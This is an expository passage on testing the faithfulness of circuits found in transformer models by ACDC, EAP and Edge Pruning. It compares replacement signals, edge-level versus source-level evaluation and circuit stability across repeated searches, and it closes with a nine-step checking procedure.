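A circuit can match the model's average behaviour without matching it on any prompt. If the model's logit difference is always 3, a circuit that gives 1 on half the prompts and 5 on the rest has the same average. Claudia Shi and colleagues (2024) therefore turned the usual criteria into statistical hypothesis tests of whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is localised in the circuit, and whether every part of the circuit is necessary. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite this work in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* as evidence that many published circuits fail strict tests of sufficiency and necessity.

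Bayat Makou and colleagues used a simpler comparison. For each of their 75 circuits, they drew 100 random sets of edges of the same size, and every circuit beat all 100. This shows that not just any set of that size would have done as well. The test is easy to pass, though, because random edges seldom form a path from input to output. It also doesn't show what the circuit leaves out.

### Testing the search itself

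Some searches could produce a circuit that does the task even if the model doesn't work that way. The risk is greatest for learned masks, because training can adjust tens of thousands of values until some combination succeeds. One control is to scramble the network's weights, which destroys what it learned, and run the same search again. If the search still returns a faithful circuit, it has created the behaviour instead of finding it. Conmy and colleagues included such a control, which they called a reset network, in their 2023 experiments. It guards against false discoveries, but a circuit can pass it and still be incomplete.

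The opposite control checks whether the method can detect a difference known to exist. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. After one opening token, the model must copy an answer from earlier in the prompt, and after another, it must ignore the prompt and use a memorised table. Seven learned both rules. In six of these, disabling the attention heads after the first layer damaged only copying, and disabling the MLPs after the first layer damaged only the memorised rule.

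In these six models, the circuits ACDC found for the same rule shared 79% of their combined edges on average, while circuits for different rules shared 21%. Edges found for only one rule did not help with the other. This makes the team's main result, that circuits differed in structure but not in function, harder to dismiss as a failure of the tests.

### The replacement signal changes the circuit

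The result of every test so far depends on what the missing edges carry. Miller and colleagues (2024) showed that measured faithfulness varies with this choice. The circuits ACDC finds also vary with it. When Chen and colleagues varied the order of the heads on IOI, the circuits averaged 353 edges if the missing edges carried corrupted signals and 2,195 if they carried zeros, at the same threshold. The larger circuits were slightly less accurate.

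Yu and colleagues argue that corrupted signals make the test too lenient. In their IOI experiment, each edge's clean and corrupted signals had an average cosine similarity of 0.996, where 1 means two vectors point in the same direction. The similarity was 0.943 with average signals and 0.597 with signals from an unrelated sentence. They conclude that a patched edge may still pass on a lot of information about the task.

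High similarity alone doesn't establish this. The two IOI prompts differed by one name, so their signals should be nearly the same, and the small remaining difference may contain everything that matters for the answer. Replacing signals with zeros has the reverse problem, because it also removes constants that later nodes may rely on. A circuit that fails when the other signals are set to zero may be missing part of the mechanism, or only those constants.

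In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, circuit accuracy depended heavily on what replaced the signals on the missing edges. ACDC found the circuits using corrupted signals, and on subject–verb agreement they kept 89.5–93.8% of the full models' accuracy on average. With zeros instead, they chose the right verb only 33–51% of the time, and on the copying task the accuracy of circuits in the larger models dropped to near zero.

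The choice of replacement signal also affects which edges a circuit needs. With corrupted signals, it needs only the edges that carry the difference between the prompts. With zeros, it also has to supply what the prompts have in common. A circuit of 353 edges can therefore be complete when tested with corrupted signals but much too small when tested with zeros, so "the correct circuit" is defined only for a specified replacement signal.

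### Counting edges that the circuit does not contain

A test can also make a small circuit look complete by keeping extra edges clean. Bayat Makou and colleagues distinguish edge-level evaluation, which keeps only the selected edges clean, from source-level evaluation, which keeps every edge leaving a selected edge's sending node clean. In GPT-2 Small, a head in the first layer sends its output to 12 MLPs, 132 later heads and the logits, so selecting one of its edges would keep all 145 clean under source-level evaluation.

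Bayat Makou and colleagues compared edge-level and source-level accuracy on the edges that ACDC had selected under every type of input they tried. Across the five Pythia models, accuracy ranged from 0.12 to 0.62 at the edge level and from 0.51 to 0.99 at the source level. The gap grew from 0.22 in the smallest model to 0.85 in the largest, where a fragment of a circuit scored almost as well as a whole one at the source level. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, most circuit studies keep all the outgoing connections of the chosen nodes, so published scores may be high even when many edges are missing.

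### Searching again with different inputs

If a circuit contains the whole mechanism, a second search on slightly different prompts should return nearly the same edges. EAP fails this test on IOI. When Chen and colleagues changed only the names in the prompts, EAP returned different circuits, and the circuits overlapped less as the researchers kept more edges.

ACDC's copying circuits in Pythia also varied between searches. To see how much of this variation came from the inputs, Bayat Makou and colleagues sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in Pythia's training data. They matched the bands for word length and added a mixed control as a fifth condition. Copying follows the same rule for rare and common words, so a difference between circuits doesn't necessarily mean the task changed.

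| Model | Shared edges, same band | Shared edges, different bands | Circuit accuracy kept by edges found in all five conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 79% | 76% | 71% |
| Pythia-160M | 59% | 56% | 67% |
| Pythia-410M | 45% | 43% | 53% |
| Pythia-1B | 48% | 47% | 45% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 38% | 37% | 14% |

Changing the word frequency reduced the overlap by only one to three percentage points more than repeating the search did. Most of the variation therefore comes from the search.

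The last column shows the result of keeping only the edges that all five conditions share. In Pythia-1.4B, that set is far too small. Keeping the edges found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the gap to the full circuits in all models with more than 70 million parameters. So few edges appear in every circuit probably because ACDC's choice among interchangeable edges varies.

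Edges found for only one band were also not specialised for it. When Bayat Makou and colleagues added them to the shared edges, accuracy on words in other bands improved 81–97% as much as on words in the edges' own band. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by only one to three percentage points.

The complement test did not detect any of this variation. Removing the circuit reduced accuracy to exactly 0% in 69 of the 75 cases and to at most 0.44% in the others. By that standard, every circuit was necessary, even if it overlapped little with the others.

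Testing circuits on each other's inputs gave some evidence that certain circuits were too small. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found with rarer words scored 92.1% on common words, while circuits found with common words scored 71.7% on rarer ones. The rare-word circuits were also larger. Circuits for the rarest band of words contained about 3.2% of the model's edges, compared with 2.5% for the most common band. The smaller circuits were sufficient for the words used to find them but not for the whole task. On subject–verb agreement, however, the pattern reversed in four of the five models.

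### Does a circuit have a true size?

Chen and colleagues ran their search for IOI circuits 20 times, penalising overlap between the circuits. The circuits averaged 929 edges and an accuracy of 99.6%. Only 11 edges appeared in all 20 circuits, while 7,382, or 23% of the model's edges, appeared in at least one. Those 11 edges alone were over 90% accurate, and three of them alone were 86.7% accurate. Even without the penalty, the circuits found by 20 searches from different random starting points had only 20 edges in common.

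These results allow at least two interpretations. Chen and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 performs the task through many partly redundant routes, all active in normal use, and that each search finds one workable selection of them. On this view, an ordinary circuit is a small sample of the mechanism. Another interpretation is that the test is too easy. A circuit passes on IOI if it scores one name above the other, and it may do this by a method the full model doesn't use.

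The three-edge circuit looks like an example of the second possibility. It runs through the negative head 10.7, which normally lowers the logits of names it attends to. Nothing in the circuit directs this head's attention, so it should attend to every position equally. It would then suppress the repeated name twice and the other name once, leaving the right answer ahead. If this explanation is correct, the circuit solves IOI by counting names, whereas the full model relies on heads that find and copy the right one.

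A stricter objective also makes the circuits more alike. When Chen and colleagues trained Edge Pruning on IOI only to choose the right name, the least similar pair of circuits shared 6.4% of their combined edges. When they trained it to match the model's probabilities over the whole vocabulary, the lowest overlap was 34%, so two circuits could still differ in most of their edges, and the average circuit grew from 320 edges to 499. They attribute the greater agreement to edges that preserve the model's general output but do nothing for the task. It could equally be that some circuits pass a loose test but fail a strict one.

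Chen and colleagues prove that many different selections of edges must give nearly the same total when the edges' contributions approximately add up, so some variety among circuits would remain even if edges never interacted. For example, there are about 30 million ways to choose 10 edges from 30. If their totals lie between 0 and 10 logits, sorting them into steps of 0.01 puts an average of 30,000 selections in each step. The model's answer changes only if the total crosses the boundary between the two names, so many of those selections lead to the same answer. The proof doesn't show which of them the model relies on.

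Whether a circuit is too small therefore depends on what it is meant to describe. The smallest set that can do the task may have three edges. Even fewer may be common to every working circuit, since accurate circuits for each order of the names can leave out all three. Thousands of edges may take part in at least one working circuit, and a single search with any of these methods returns only one selection of them.

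### A procedure for checking a circuit

1. Decide what the circuit should explain, then choose the prompts, metric and replacement signal to match. A circuit meant to predict interventions must include alternative routes.
2. Run the search at least three times on fresh samples of prompts. With ACDC, also change the order of the heads. Keep the edges that most runs select.
3. Test this circuit at the edge level on new prompts, including kinds that the search did not use. Look at individual prompts as well as the average, and compare the circuit with random ones of the same size.
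4. Repeat the test with a second replacement signal. If the score collapses, state which signal the circuit depends on.
5. Remove the circuit from the model. If the rest performs above chance, search it for another route.
6. Remove matching parts from the circuit and the model, starting with random subsets. Then remove whole groups of heads that seem to do the same job, and finish with a greedy search for the largest gap.
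7. When a gap appears, find the parts that keep the full model working, add them to the circuit and repeat step 6.
8. Run the search on a copy of the model with scrambled weights, to check that it does not find a circuit there too.
9. Report how many edges appeared in every run, in most runs and in at least one, along with the size of the final circuit.
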